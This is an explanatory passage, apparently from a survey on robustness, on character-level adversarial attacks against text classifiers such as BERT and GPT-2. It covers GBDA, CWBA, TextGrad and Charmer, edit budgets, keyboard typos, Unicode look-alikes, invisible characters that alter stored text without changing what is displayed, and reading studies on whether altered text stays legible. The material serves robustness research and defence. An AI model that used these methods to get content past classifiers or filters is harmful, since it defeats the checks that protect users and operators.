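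At each step, GBDA draws ten mixed versions of the text and changes the scores to reduce the average loss across these versions. The loss has three parts. The first is the margin loss. The second is a fluency penalty, which is high if the mixture puts weight on tokens that a language model gives a low probability based on the tokens before them.

The third part penalizes changes in meaning, measured with BERTScore. BERTScore represents each token by a vector that depends on the surrounding text. It then matches every token of the original with the most similar token of the altered text and averages the similarities, giving more weight to rare words. The penalty is one minus this average.

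Both penalties have to work on mixtures, so the language model needs the same tokenizer as the target classifier. For BERT, Guo and colleagues trained a separate language model with BERT's tokenizer.

GBDA updates the scores for 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.3, using Adam, a version of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each score. It then draws up to 100 real texts, choosing one token per row according to the final scores, and stops when the classifier gives one a wrong label. The attack needs several tries because it minimized the loss on the mixtures, and a real text drawn from the same scores may still get the correct label.

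An attacker can also try the texts on a different classifier. Guo and colleagues optimized token scores against GPT-2, then sampled up to 1,000 texts per story and tested them on BERT until BERT misclassified one. Testing on BERT requires only its predicted labels, not its class scores.

One of the stories reports that the European Commission is about to approve "accession talks with Turkey". GBDA changed "Turkey" to "Barcelona" and "European Commission" to "eurozone Union", and GPT-2 labelled the story Business instead of World. Without the fluency penalty, the altered story contained "Thecom Commission" and "accessrage negotiations". Such words arise when the attack picks a word piece that attaches to the word before it.

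GBDA's fluency penalty suppresses these malformed words, but a character-level attack needs something quite similar, an unexpected piece inside a word that people can still recognize. GBDA also only replaces tokens one for one. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not easily extend to insertions and deletions, and that its table is far larger than needed for attacks that change only a few tokens.

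### CWBA: changing the middle of a word

Liu and colleagues use the same kind of mixture in CWBA, but only inside the words that rank highest by gradient. Many of these words are single tokens at first, so there is no piece inside them to replace. CWBA therefore splits each chosen word in its own way:

1. Find the longest subtoken in the first half of the word and use it as the start piece.
2. Find the longest subtoken in the second half and use it as the end piece.
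3. Let the model's ordinary tokenizer split whatever remains into middle pieces.

The pieces of "dallas" are "da", "ll" and "as". CWBA keeps the first and last and looks for a replacement for "ll", such as "11", which gives "da11as". A longer replacement would insert characters and a shorter one would delete some, so replacing pieces can reproduce all four types of character edit. In a sentence about French politics, CWBA changed "French" to "Fr€nch", and BERT labelled the word as an organization instead of a nationality.

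CWBA turns only the middle pieces into mixtures. Attacking two words with one middle piece each requires about 60,000 scores, compared with 1.3 million for GBDA on a 43-token story.

CWBA also computes the margin loss twice, once for the mixtures and once with each mixture's full weight on its top token. Suppose κ is 7 and the mixtures put the wrong label 8 points ahead, but the top tokens alone leave the correct label 1 point ahead. The loss for the mixtures is zero, so an attack that used only this loss could stop, even though the text made from the top tokens would fail. The loss for the top tokens is 1 + 7 = 8, so CWBA keeps searching.

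Picking the top token is a sudden switch, so it has no usable gradient. To get around this, Jang and colleagues had already proposed a straight-through version of Gumbel-softmax, which runs the model on the single chosen token but updates the scores using the gradient of the mixture. CWBA does something similar, but in the formula that Liu and colleagues give, only the weight of the top token carries a gradient. This part of the loss can therefore lower the score of a token that doesn't work, but information about which other token would be better has to come from the loss for the mixture.

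The total loss also includes penalties for changes in appearance and length. To change the label of a whole text, CWBA takes 300 steps with Adam at a learning rate of 0.3, with κ set to 7. For labels of single words, it takes 100 steps, with κ set to 5. The temperature stays at 1 throughout, and the two margin losses have equal weight.

After these steps, CWBA draws a real text and runs the classifier on it. If the search has failed, it starts again with one more word. Each failure adds a round of optimization, so an attack that goes from two words to 15 takes 14 rounds, or 4,200 optimization steps.

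### Problems in the published description of CWBA

Liu and colleagues write that CWBA's noise comes from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, but Gumbel-softmax requires Gumbel noise. This is one of a few problems in reproducing CWBA from the paper. If three tokens have scores of 0.5, 1.0 and 0, they come out on top about 31, 51 and 19 percent of the time with Gumbel noise. With uniform noise, the figures are 12.5, 87.5 and 0 percent, because uniform noise can never lift a token past another that leads by a full point.

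The attack might still work with uniform noise, since the weights would still add up to one and the scores would still have gradients. But the mixtures would no longer approximate samples from the token probabilities, and the search would try fewer alternatives.

The starting scores are also unclear. Liu and colleagues describe them as one-hot, which would mean a score of one for the original token and zero for every other token. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and a temperature of 1, the original token would then get only about 0.01 percent of the weight. The program presumably starts from larger scores, as GBDA does.

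The printed algorithm's test for failure appears to be reversed. It treats the search as failed and adds more words if the adversarial loss is below κ. Suppose the wrong label leads by 5 points for both the mixture and the top token. Each margin loss is 7 − 5 = 2, and their sum, 4, is below κ, so the algorithm would discard this result although the classifier is clearly wrong. If the correct label led by 5 points instead, the sum would be 24, and the algorithm would draw a text that will probably fail.

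This is almost certainly a misprint, since Liu and colleagues explain elsewhere that CWBA adds words until it has reduced the loss enough. An attack that discarded its best results would also be unlikely to reach the success rates they report.

### What happens when the tokenizer splits the text again

GBDA and CWBA optimize tokens, but a classifier normally receives text and splits it with its own tokenizer, which can produce different tokens from those the attack optimized. For example, CWBA might join "bo", "sl" and "on" into "boslon", which the tokenizer splits into "bos" and "lon". GBDA once joined "jui" and "cy" into "juicy", which the tokenizer split into "juic" and "y". The classifier then uses different embeddings from the ones the attack tested.

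Guo and colleagues found that re-tokenization changed about 2 percent of tokens and had little effect on the attack's success. They calculated all their results after re-tokenization. An attacker could also keep sampling texts until one keeps the same tokens when it is re-tokenized.

The problem is more common with CWBA. Liu and colleagues found that 31.2 percent of words split differently afterwards, but this caused only 3 percent of attacks to fail. The much higher share is unsurprising because CWBA is designed to produce misspellings, while GBDA favours ordinary words. The two figures are not fully comparable, since the GBDA figure counts tokens and the CWBA figure counts words.

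The 3 percent may refer to all attacks, though this is not entirely clear. Liu and colleagues also attribute 35 percent of all failures to re-tokenization and the other 65 percent to searches that did not reduce the loss enough. If re-tokenization makes 3 percent of all attacks fail, the overall failure rate should be about 3 ÷ 0.35 = 8.6 percent. The average failure rate over their eight datasets is about 7.5 percent, so this reading is plausible.

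The wide margin probably helps an altered text survive, because the scores can shift by several points without restoring the correct label.

Another likely reason is that different splits of the same word often have similar effects on a model. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three small language models on ordinary text split into unusual pieces. Averaged over 20 benchmarks, Qwen 2.5 kept 93.4 percent of its normal performance, Llama 3.1 kept 87.7 percent and OLMo 2 kept 73.1 percent. Performance fell further as the pieces got smaller. Changing "bo", "sl" and "on" to "bos" and "lon" is mild compared with the splits in that study.

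This evidence is indirect because Zheng and colleagues tested models trained to follow instructions, while Liu and colleagues attacked BERT and similar classifiers. It also may not apply to every language. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) compares a model's outputs when identical text is split into tokens differently, and concludes that robustness to these differences depends on the language.

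Re-tokenization still gives the attacker less control over the result, and Liu and colleagues call it the main limitation of CWBA. They make the start and end pieces as long as possible because long pieces, unlike short ones, rarely combine with a neighbouring letter to form another vocabulary entry.

### What the vocabulary allows

CWBA can only use replacements that exist as subtokens in the vocabulary. Liu and colleagues counted the attachable subtokens of each length, and the table compares their counts with the number of possible strings of the same length from a 26-letter alphabet.

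| Length | Subtokens in the vocabulary | Possible strings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 letter | 26 | 26 | 100% |
| 2 letters | 438 | 676 | 65% |
| 3 letters | 1,438 | 17,576 | 8% |
| 4 letters | 1,573 | 456,976 | 0.3% |
| 5 letters | 695 | 11,881,376 | 0.006% |

(Liu and colleagues print a ratio of 0.03 for four letters, but their own counts give 0.003.)

If the middle piece is a single letter, CWBA can replace it with any other letter. For longer pieces, a smaller share of the one-letter changes produces a piece that is in the vocabulary. A two-letter piece can be changed by one letter in 50 ways, and about 32 of the results would be in the vocabulary if they were as likely to be there as other two-letter strings. On the same assumption, about six of the 75 one-letter changes to a three-letter piece would be available. CWBA may therefore have to change several letters at once to replace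 a longer piece, even if changing one would be enough to fool the classifier.

This probably explains some of CWBA's long edit distances. An attack that edits characters directly, such as Charmer, does not have this restriction. The replacements available to CWBA vary with the model's vocabulary, so the attack's results depend on the tokenizer as well as the network.

### Computing gradients on real texts

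Another approach is to give the classifier real tokens at every step. *TextGrad* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022) does this with two sets of probabilities, one for whether the attack changes each position and one for which candidate token it puts there. A language model predicts the candidates from the surrounding text, so TextGrad does not need to score every token in the vocabulary.

At each step, TextGrad draws 20 real texts from these probabilities, computes a gradient for each one and uses their average to adjust the probabilities. If this pushes a probability above one or makes the expected number of changes too high, TextGrad moves to the nearest values that satisfy the limits, a procedure called projected gradient descent. In their main tests, Hou and colleagues limited the number of changed tokens to 25 percent of the number of words.

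TextGrad draws real texts throughout, so it does not optimize a mixture of tokens that corresponds to no actual text. Like HotFlip, it uses a gradient to estimate the effect of replacing one token with another, and this estimate can be inaccurate because a replacement is a large change. Averaging over 20 texts makes the estimate less random but does not remove this error.

TextGrad stops optimising for misclassification sooner than CWBA because its margin loss has no confidence parameter κ and reaches zero as soon as the classifier is wrong. From then on, the search only improves fluency. On SST-2 sentences, TextGrad took about a third of GBDA's running time. But like GBDA, it favours fluent text and replaces whole tokens, so it does not directly solve how to choose good misspellings.

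Gradients are probably not worth using for character changes. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tried a projected-gradient version of their attack, Charmer, and found that it did worse than Charmer's greedy search. This single result does not rule out a better gradient method.

The more recent character-level attack in *Robustness in Both Domains* does not use gradients to choose its edits either. It picks six positions at random, tests each with a space as Charmer does, and keeps the best one. The model can process all six trial texts in one forward pass, so the attack takes little enough compute to run repeatedly during training.

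## How are length and appearance held close to the original?

Attacks must keep the altered text close to the original, because an attack free to rewrite the text could turn a business story into a sports report, and the classifier would be right to change its label. Some attacks set a hard limit on the number of edits, while others add a penalty to the loss.

### Limits and prices

Abad Rocamora and colleagues limited Charmer to 10 edits per text, or 20 on AG News, where the texts are much longer. Charmer makes one edit per step, so the limit is easy to enforce. The attack fails if the classifier still assigns the correct label after the last permitted step.

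A penalty on each edit discourages edits but sets no maximum. Suppose an attack minimizes the margin loss plus the total penalty, and can choose between a text with three edits and a margin loss of 2 and a text with nine edits and a margin loss of 0. With a penalty of 0.2 per edit, the totals are 2.6 and 1.8, so the attack picks the nine-edit text. With a penalty of 0.5, the totals are 3.5 and 4.5, so it picks the three-edit text. A hard limit of five edits would exclude the nine-edit text whatever the penalty.

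A hard limit also defines a finite set of texts, and it is sometimes possible to prove that none of them changes the label. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, did this for convolutional networks, which scan a text a few characters at a time. They calculated the most that one edit can reduce the correct label's lead over the other labels. If the lead is 5 points and an edit can remove at most 2, no two edits can change the label. On AG News, they guaranteed a correct label against any single edit for 38.80 percent of stories, and against any two edits for 13.93 percent. A failed attack doesn't give this guarantee, because a better attack might succeed within the same limit.

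The set of permitted texts also depends on which types of edit are allowed. *AdaptDel* (2025), which presents another method for proving such guarantees, defines edit distance for any chosen combination of deletions, insertions and replacements. If only deletions are allowed, "economy" can become "econmy" in one edit, but that change can't be reversed.

In CWBA, Liu and colleagues penalize the weighted mixtures of tokens that Gumbel-softmax produces according to how much they differ from the original subtoken in appearance and length. Edit distance is hard to use in this search because it is a whole number that depends on the finished spelling, so it has no gradient for these mixtures.

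### The penalty for appearance

Liu and colleagues draw every subtoken in the vocabulary as an image in the Helvetica font. The image-recognition network ResNet50 then turns each image into a vector. Subtokens that look alike, such as "ll" and "11", should get similar vectors.

During the attack, CWBA averages these vectors using the same weights as for the token embeddings. The penalty is the distance between this average and the vector of the original subtoken:

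visual penalty = ‖(sum of weight × image vector) − original image vector‖

Suppose the image vectors have only two dimensions, with "ll" at (4, 1), "11" at (4, 2) and "ks" at (1, 5). A mixture with 75 percent of its weight on "11" and 25 percent on "ks" averages (3.25, 2.75), which is about 1.9 from "ll". Moving all the weight to "11" reduces the distance to 1, while moving it all to "ks" increases it to 5. The penalty changes smoothly with the weights, so its gradient guides the search towards look-alikes.

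How similar two characters measure depends on the font and the network. "l" and "1" look more alike in some fonts than in others, and the similarity a network computes may not match what a reader sees. *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations* (2023), for example, compares five ways of turning characters into visual features, the simplest of which uses the pixels themselves.

### The penalty for length

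The length penalty works in the same way, with the number of characters in place of the image vector:

length penalty = |(sum of weight × length) − original length|

If a mixture has 75 percent of its weight on a two-letter token and 25 percent on a three-letter token, its average length is 2.25 letters, so the penalty for replacing "ll" with it is 0.25.

CWBA adds up each penalty over all the subtokens it is replacing. The full objective is

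total loss = adversarial loss + 0.1 × visual penalty + 2 × length penalty

The adversarial loss is the sum of the margin losses for the mixtures and for their top tokens. One extra letter adds 2 to the total loss, so if the visual penalty stays the same, the letter is worthwhile only when it lowers the two margin losses by a combined total of more than 2, for instance by raising the wrong label's lead by more than 1 in each.

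Once the wrong label leads by the full 7-point margin in both cases, only the penalties still guide the search, so it moves back towards the original length and appearance until one of the leads drops below that margin.

The length penalty counts characters, while the visual penalty measures distances between ResNet50 vectors. These are on different scales, so the weights of 0.1 and 2 do not mean that length matters twenty times as much as appearance.

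### What happens without the penalties

Liu and colleagues removed each penalty in turn and then both. They attacked BERT on AG News and on CoNLL-2003, a set of news sentences with names marked. They counted edits per story on AG News and per name on CoNLL-2003.

| Penalties kept | AG News accuracy | AG News edits | CoNLL F1 | CoNLL edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 3.2% | 17.3 | 9.1 | 2.7 |
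| Length only | 2.7% | 25.6 | 8.7 | 3.3 |
| Appearance only | 3.0% | 26.7 | 9.3 | 3.2 |
| Neither | 2.4% | 37.8 | 6.2 | 4.7 |

On AG News, the two penalties together cut the number of edits by 54 percent, from 37.8 to 17.3. This weakened the attack only slightly, as adversarial accuracy rose by 0.8 percentage points. On CoNLL, the penalties cut the edits by 43 percent, and F1 after the attack rose by 2.9 points.

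The penalties overlap somewhat. On CoNLL, removing the visual penalty adds 0.6 edits and removing the length penalty adds 0.5, but removing both adds 2.0. When only one is removed, the other apparently partly compensates, which makes sense because a longer subtoken also looks different from the original.

The smaller differences in F1 on CoNLL probably mean little. In their main results, Liu and colleagues report an F1 of 14.4 and 2.9 edits for CWBA on this dataset, compared with 9.1 and 2.7 in the table, and they do not explain the difference. This 5.3-point gap is larger than any difference between the rows. The AG News figures are the same in both places.

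Liu and colleagues also tested the visual and length weights on CoNLL and on ATIS, a set of questions about air travel in which the model labels single words. They raised each weight gradually from zero while holding the other at 0.1. A higher visual weight reduced the number of edits but weakened the attack. A higher length weight also reduced the edits but barely affected the attack's success, so they chose a larger weight for length.

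They suggest that the visual penalty weakens the attack because transformers are somewhat robust to changes that look similar. A simpler explanation is that the visual penalty leaves fewer good replacements. If the original subtoken is "ll", for example, the length penalty treats all two-letter subtokens equally, but very few of them look like "ll".

The sweep did not directly test the final settings. It varied the visual weight with the length weight held at 0.1, but the final attack uses a length weight of 2. It also covered only models that label single words, while CWBA uses the same weights against models that label whole stories.

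### What the penalties miss

A mixture's average length can match the original even if none of its tokens does. Suppose CWBA is replacing a two-letter subtoken, and its mixture gives equal weight to a one-letter token and a three-letter token. The average length is two, so the length penalty is zero, but any token drawn from the mixture will be one letter too short or too long.

CWBA's other safeguards do not close this gap. The separate check on the top tokens tests only whether they fool the classifier, and CWBA computes both penalties on the mixture alone. With the temperature held at 1, the mixture may still be spread over several tokens when CWBA draws the final text.

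One solution would be to measure the difference for each token first and then average:

revised penalty = sum of weight × |length − original length|

For the even mixture above, this gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. The revised penalty is zero only if all the weight is on tokens of the right length.

The visual penalty has the same weakness. If the original's image vector is (1, 1), an even mixture of tokens at (0, 2) and (2, 0) has a penalty of zero, although neither token looks like the original. Such an exact match is less likely with real image vectors than with lengths, because the differences would have to cancel out in many dimensions instead of one.

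This is probably not a serious problem in practice, because Liu and colleagues counted edits in the finished texts, not in the mixtures, and the penalties still cut the number of edits by about half. But the counts are averages, and a penalty does not prevent a few texts from having far more edits than the rest.

Text can also keep its length and still be many edits away from the original. Replacing "ll" with "ks" keeps the length but takes two edits, and a four-letter subtoken can change completely without any length penalty. The difference in length gives only the minimum number of edits, so a three-character difference means at least three edits.

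The football review that CWBA altered shows how the two penalties differ. "Robk", "riigs", "bacy" and "staging" are as long as the original words, but "c" does not look much like "b", nor "g" like "t". In the news story about money managers, CWBA used close look-alikes, such as the zero in "econ0my" and a Hebrew letter at the end of "cnn".

Plain edit distance doesn't capture this difference, since "econ0my" and "econxmy" are each one substitution away from "economy". In *BERT-Defense*, Keller, Mackensen and Eger (2021) use a modified distance in which substitutions between visually similar characters count for less. They designed it to recover the original words from altered text, but an attack could count edits in a similar way.

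Their distance also gives less weight to some other edits. If a word has no vowels, inserting a vowel adds 0.3 to the distance instead of 1, so restoring "drvng" to "driving" adds 0.6 instead of 2. Removing a symbol that appears f times in a word adds 0.75^(f−1) each time, because a repeated symbol is more likely not to belong there. Removing three stray asterisks from one word therefore adds about 0.56 each, or 1.7 in total.

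Rearranging all the letters of a word counts as a distance of only 1. This suits simple slips such as "doctro" for "doctor", but "ginvdir" is also at distance 1 from "driving" and is much harder to read. A distance measure that helps in guessing the original word may therefore be too lenient as a limit on attacks.

No version of edit distance determines whether a reader will notice a change. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) separately requires that the text appear unmodified. Whether it does depends on context, since a misspelling that is unremarkable in a young child's homework may look suspicious in an academic paper.

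### Rules against creating another word

HotFlip forbids edits that produce a word in its vocabulary, so it would block the change from "not funny" to "now funny". It would also block the change from "stating" to "staging" made by CWBA, which has no such rule.

*Robustness in Both Domains* used Charmer to make up to two edits in captions for an image generator. The edits changed "bear" to "beer", "stop" to "shop" and "bananas" to "bandanas". The generator produced images that matched the new captions, so it had not made an error.

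They then added a rule against new English words, taken from an earlier paper on image generators. The program accepts an edit only if it reduces the number of words in the text that appear in an English dictionary. Even so, "grass" became "grads" and "surf" became "smurf", because neither new word was in the dictionary.

Counting English words can also miss edits that create new ones. Deleting the space in "not able" gives "notable", which has nearly the opposite meaning, but the rule as published accepts the edit because the count falls from two to one. It rejects a harmless typo in a name that is missing from the dictionary, because the count does not fall.

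The rule also matters when developers train a model on altered text. *Robustness in Both Domains* trains the caption-reading part of an image-and-text model to treat altered text like the original. Without the rule, this training can teach the model to treat "beer" like "bear". The model's accuracy at labelling photographs was 74.7 percent before this training, 65.5 percent after training without the rule, and 72.6 percent after training with it.

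A real-word rule makes an attack miss some valid adversarial examples, such as the football review with "staging". *Robustness in Both Domains* applied the rule to image generation and search but not to text classification, so its classification results can include edits such as "not" to "now".

### Percentage budgets

A fixed limit on edits is much stricter for a long text than for a short one. Ten edits can change a quarter of a 40-character sentence, while 20 edits affect only 2.4 percent of an 844-character news story. Some attacks therefore use a percentage limit instead.

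HotFlip can change at most 10 percent of a text's characters, so it can make up to nine edits to the 98-character story about Soweto's birthday. When any wrong label with at least 50 percent confidence counted as a success, HotFlip changed an average of 4.18 percent of the characters in the stories Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked.

A budget for the whole text still lets an attack concentrate its edits in one word. Nine edits are enough to replace all eight letters of "optimism", the word that sets the tone of the Soweto story. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026), a study of typing and speech errors, avoids this by fixing the number of edits per word and the share of words to change. It also leaves numbers unchanged, because changing a digit could change the correct answer to a question.

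CWBA's cap of 15 words per story is also a hard limit, but CWBA has no hard limit on the edits in each word.

Some budgets also restrict the type of edit. *Robustness Evaluation of OCR-based Visual Document Understanding under Multi-Modal Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tests models that read scanned documents. It replaces 10 percent of the characters but allows no insertions or deletions, so that every token stays in its place. This also keeps the length the same, which CWBA's length penalty encourages but does not guarantee.

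### Keyboard neighbours

Another way to restrict edits is to allow only common typing mistakes. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) generates typos from each language's keyboard layout. A replacement usually comes from hitting a key next to the intended one, and an insertion from hitting both keys at once.

Limiting replacements to neighbouring keys greatly reduces the number of possible texts. If each key has about six neighbours, an 844-character story has about 5,000 possible single replacements, compared with more than 140,000 possible single edits using Charmer's alphabet for AG News. Ebrahimi and colleagues regarded the keyboard limit as a handicap for the attacker, so they allowed it to use any character in their black-box comparison.

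Keyboard neighbours and look-alikes are different sets. On a standard English keyboard, the limit would allow "econ0my", since zero is next to "o", but it would also allow "econpmy". Of the four changes in the football review, it would block "robk", "riigs" and "bacy" but allow "staging", because "g" is just below "t". "Staging" is also the only one of the four that a real-word rule would block.

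Even realistic typos can make a text unreadable if there are enough of them. *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (2026) generates keyboard typos at three settings, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, where higher values mean more extensive editing. The paper treats 0.7 as a stress test rather than as normal typing, and cautions that typos at higher settings may remove information needed for the task.

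## How far can a word be altered and still be read?

"Probelm" and "prkylem" are both at edit distance 2 from "problem", but the first is far easier to read. Psychologists have studied such differences since the 1970s, mostly by timing people as they read altered text.

### Letters in the wrong order

Rawlinson's doctoral thesis at Nottingham University, *The Significance of Letter Position in Word Recognition* (1976), reported about 36 experiments with adults and children. In one design, he kept the first two and last two letters of each word and shuffled the rest, so "problem" might become "prlboem". For comparison, he replaced the middle letters with x's, as in "prxxxem". He concluded that readers identify middle letters largely regardless of position, while the beginnings and endings of words also work as larger units.

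In 2003 a jumbled text spread across the internet, claiming that Cambridge University had found that letter order doesn't matter as long as the first and last letters are in the right place. *The 'Cambridge email'*, written by reading researchers at the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge, traces the claim to Rawlinson and explains why it is wrong. For example, if only the first and last letters had to be in place, nobody could tell "salt" from "slat".

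An earlier page from the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit applies the same rule to three news sentences, which get steadily harder to read. "Vheclie" (vehicle) is easy, "ineesacrs" (increases) takes some effort, and "magltheuansr" (manslaughter) is almost unreadable. The famous text is much easier because most of its short words are intact and its changes are mostly swaps of nearby letters that roughly keep the sound of the word and don't form another word.

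Rayner, White and colleagues (2006), in *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, measured how much swapped letters slow reading. They tracked the eye movements of 30 students who read 80 sentences, with two neighbouring letters swapped in about 40 percent of the words. The students read normal text at 255 words a minute. Their speed fell to 227 with swaps in the middle of words, 189 with swaps at the end and 163 with swaps at the beginning.

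Rayner and colleagues compared this with a 1975 experiment in which the letters were wrong rather than out of order. The table gives reading times as multiples of the time for normal text.

| Place of the change | Letters swapped | Look-alike letters | Other letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 1.1 (probelm) | 2 (pncblem) | 3 (prkylem) |
| End | 1.3 (problme) | 2 (problnc) | 3 (problky) |
| Beginning | 1.6 (rpoblem) | 2.5 (qroblem) | 4 (fyoblem) |

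The columns come from two studies, so they're only roughly comparable, but the differences are large. "Qroblem" is one edit away from "problem" and "probelm" is two, yet "qroblem" belongs to the group that slowed readers far more. Wrong letters also reduced comprehension, except for look-alike letters in the middle of words. With swapped letters, readers answered questions about the sentences accurately, although half the readers said they had not understood a few words.

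Warrington, McGowan and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of Adult Aging on Letter Position Coding in Reading*, found the same order of difficulty in 20 young and 20 older adults. They swapped letters in every word of five letters or more, and the readers still answered 94 percent of the questions correctly. The readers then reread the sentences and circled any words they didn't understand. Of the 40 readers, 31 circled no word with swapped letters, and nobody circled more than two, but they circled about nine out of ten random strings such as "eoynam".

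These conditions made reading easier. The instructions warned people that letters might be mixed up, they had already read the sentences once before the circling task, and none of the swaps produced a real word. Still, the results suggest that one swap per word slows readers but usually doesn't stop them. *Flexible letter-position coding in Chinese-English L2 bilinguals* reviews earlier work which found that swaps disrupt reading more when the two letters are further apart, though a meaningful sentence makes the altered word easier to identify.

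Part of the explanation may be purely visual. In *A compositional neural code in high-level visual cortex*, Agrawal, Hari and Arun (2020) asked people to find the odd string in an array of otherwise identical ones. "OFRGET" stands out among copies of "FORGET", while "FOGRET" is hard to spot, although both are at edit distance 2. The researchers treated a slow search as a sign that two strings look alike. They then built a model that represents a string as a weighted sum of responses to its letters, with weights that depend on position. For six-letter strings, the model predicted search times better than a measure based on Levenshtein distance.

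### Look-alikes from other alphabets

An attack can also replace a letter with a character that resembles it. If the replacement is an ordinary letter, people tend to notice. In *One more trip to Barcetona*, Perea, Labusch and colleagues (2023) asked Spanish speakers whether strings were correctly spelled words. For common words, misspellings with a look-alike letter, such as "votume", were no more likely to pass as correct than misspellings with a dissimilar letter, such as "vosume". But when city names appeared for only a fifth of a second, people made errors on 18.4 percent of look-alike misspellings such as "Barcetona", compared with 8.7 percent of those like "Barcesona". The task tests whether people notice a misspelling, and people who notice one can still know which word was meant.

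Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character in the world's scripts, offers many more substitutes. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (Eger, Şahin and colleagues, 2019) introduced VIPER, a program that uses them. Each character has a set probability of being replaced, and VIPER picks the substitute from a list of up to 20. It needs no access to the target classifier. Eger and colleagues compiled the lists in three ways.

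To build the image-based list, a program draws each character on a grid of 24 by 24 pixels, which gives 576 brightness values, and looks for characters with similar values. The neighbours it finds include the digit "1" for "i" and the Greek capital lambda, which looks like an "A" without its crossbar, for "A".

The description-based list uses official Unicode names. "Latin small letter a with grave" qualifies as a substitute for "Latin small letter a" because both names refer to the same letter in the same case. But names can mislead, since the Cyrillic small letter i also qualifies as a substitute for "i", though it looks like a mirrored "n". On average, the image-based and description-based lists share only four or five of their 20 characters.

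The easy list gives each upper- and lower-case English letter one hand-picked substitute, which is the same letter with a diacritic (a small mark above or below it). For example, "professor" becomes something like "přôfêssoř".

To test whether people could read altered sentences, Eger and colleagues asked six university employees and students to write out the originals. Even when VIPER replaced each character with a probability of 80 percent, the participants recovered at least 93 percent of characters on average, whichever list it used. They got 75 percent of sentences exactly right with the easy list, and 72.5 percent when the sentences were unaltered, since people make mistakes even when copying clean text.

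If errors were independent, a reader who got 93 percent of characters right would get only about 70 percent of five-letter words entirely right (0.93⁵). The real figure is probably higher, since errors tend to cluster in the hardest words, but Eger and colleagues did not report how many words people recovered.

Text altered with the image-based list was the hardest to read. That list can turn "h" into "b", while the description-based list always keeps some version of the same letter. The image-based list also changes digits and punctuation. In one sentence about a factory shutdown, VIPER changed "3,000 workers" to "3,080". Readers can often work out an altered letter from the rest of the word, but they can't tell from "3,080" that the 8 should be a 0.

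Other experiments confirm that diacritics do little harm to reading. Duñabeitia, Perea and Labusch (2023), in *Rëâdīńg wõrdš wîth ōrńåmêńtš*, showed 44 Spanish speakers a word such as "amigo" or "ãmîgô" for three quarters of a second and asked which of two letters it contained. The participants were as fast with the marks as without, and their accuracy fell only from 96.0 to 94.7 percent. Finding a letter is easier than understanding a text, but Boucher, Blessing and colleagues (2023), in *When Vision Fails*, report a user study in which small added marks did not affect comprehension.

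### Changes that don't show on screen

The least visible changes alter the stored text but not its appearance. Computers store characters as numbers, and two different numbers can produce the same shape. For example, the Latin and Cyrillic letters "x" look the same (*Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts*, 2024). Unicode also contains characters with no visible shape, some of which control how the surrounding text appears. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) describes how to use them to add, hide or reorder stored characters while the screen still shows the original text.

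When character changes don't show on screen, a person can read the altered text as easily as the original, however many of these changes it contains, and will give it the same label. The classifier still receives the changed characters unless a program cleans the text first.

These changes depend on how a device displays text. A font that draws two characters slightly differently, or software that shows a symbol in place of an invisible character, can reveal them.

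### LEGIT: asking people to compare altered words

When a change to a word is noticeable but doesn't make the word clearly unreadable, someone has to judge whether it can still be read. *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations* presents LEGIT, a collection of 30,320 such judgements on altered English words. The researchers started with the 10,000 most frequent words in a large collection of web text and kept the 7,600 with 4 to 14 letters.

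The share of letters replaced and the rank of each substitute control how strongly a word is altered. A rank 1 substitute is the character most similar to the original letter, and a rank 25 substitute is the 25th most similar. The substitutes come from 12,287 Unicode characters in more than 100 scripts. The researchers ranked them by similarity in three ways. One method compares pixels directly, and the other two compare the outputs of the neural networks CLIP and TrOCR, the second of which is trained to read text in images.

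Workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site saw two altered versions of a word side by side, without the original. They could answer that the left or the right one was easier to read, that both were equally legible, or that both were illegible. If a worker preferred one version, they could read that one, but the other may or may not have been legible. The researchers therefore used these preferences to compare the two versions, but left the rejected one out of the data on whether single words are legible.

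Random settings would produce many easy comparisons, such as a barely changed word next to a heavily altered one. To avoid this, the researchers collected the data in three rounds. In the first, they replaced about half the letters on average, with substitutes around rank 25. After each round, they moved the settings for the two versions closer together and reduced their random variation to make the next comparisons harder.

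The training and validation pairs each received one judgement, and the 4,113 test pairs each received three. All three workers agreed on 49.1 percent of the test pairs, and at least two agreed on 92.7 percent. The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because if three people chose at random among the four options, at least two would agree 62.5 percent of the time. All three would agree only 6.25 percent of the time, so 49.1 percent is strong evidence that people largely perceive legibility in the same way.

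The researchers kept 150 workers and excluded 686 who failed an initial quality check, many of whom appeared to be answering carelessly. Workers typically took 30 to 45 seconds to complete a batch of 20 pairs, or about two seconds per pair. LEGIT therefore measures what people can read at a glance, and they might decipher more with time.

### Predicting whether a word is legible

The researchers used these judgements to train models for two tasks: deciding whether an altered word is legible, and deciding which of two versions is more legible. The best model is based on TrOCR. It receives a picture of the altered word next to the original and produces a score, s, which is above zero if it considers the word legible. For two versions with scores s₁ and s₂,

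probability that version 1 is more legible = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(s₂ − s₁))

Scores of 2.0 and 0.5, for example, give a probability of about 82 percent. Training on both tasks at once improved results on each. The table compares this model with simpler ones and gives F1 for the answer "legible".

| Method | Legible or not (F1) | More legible version (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same answer | 0.677 | 0.500 |
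| Settings only | 0.665 | 0.744 |
| Pixel similarity | 0.845 | 0.790 |
| TrOCR similarity, no training on LEGIT | 0.868 | 0.781 |
| ByT5-base, a text-only model | 0.889 | 0.769 |
| TrOCR trained on both tasks | 0.905 | 0.858 |

The method in the second row uses only the share of letters replaced and the rank of the substitutes. It is correct 68.0 percent of the time, compared with 51.2 percent for a program that calls every word legible. Its F1 is slightly lower than that program's, but F1 understates how well it does. The two settings give some information about legibility, but far less than the characters themselves.

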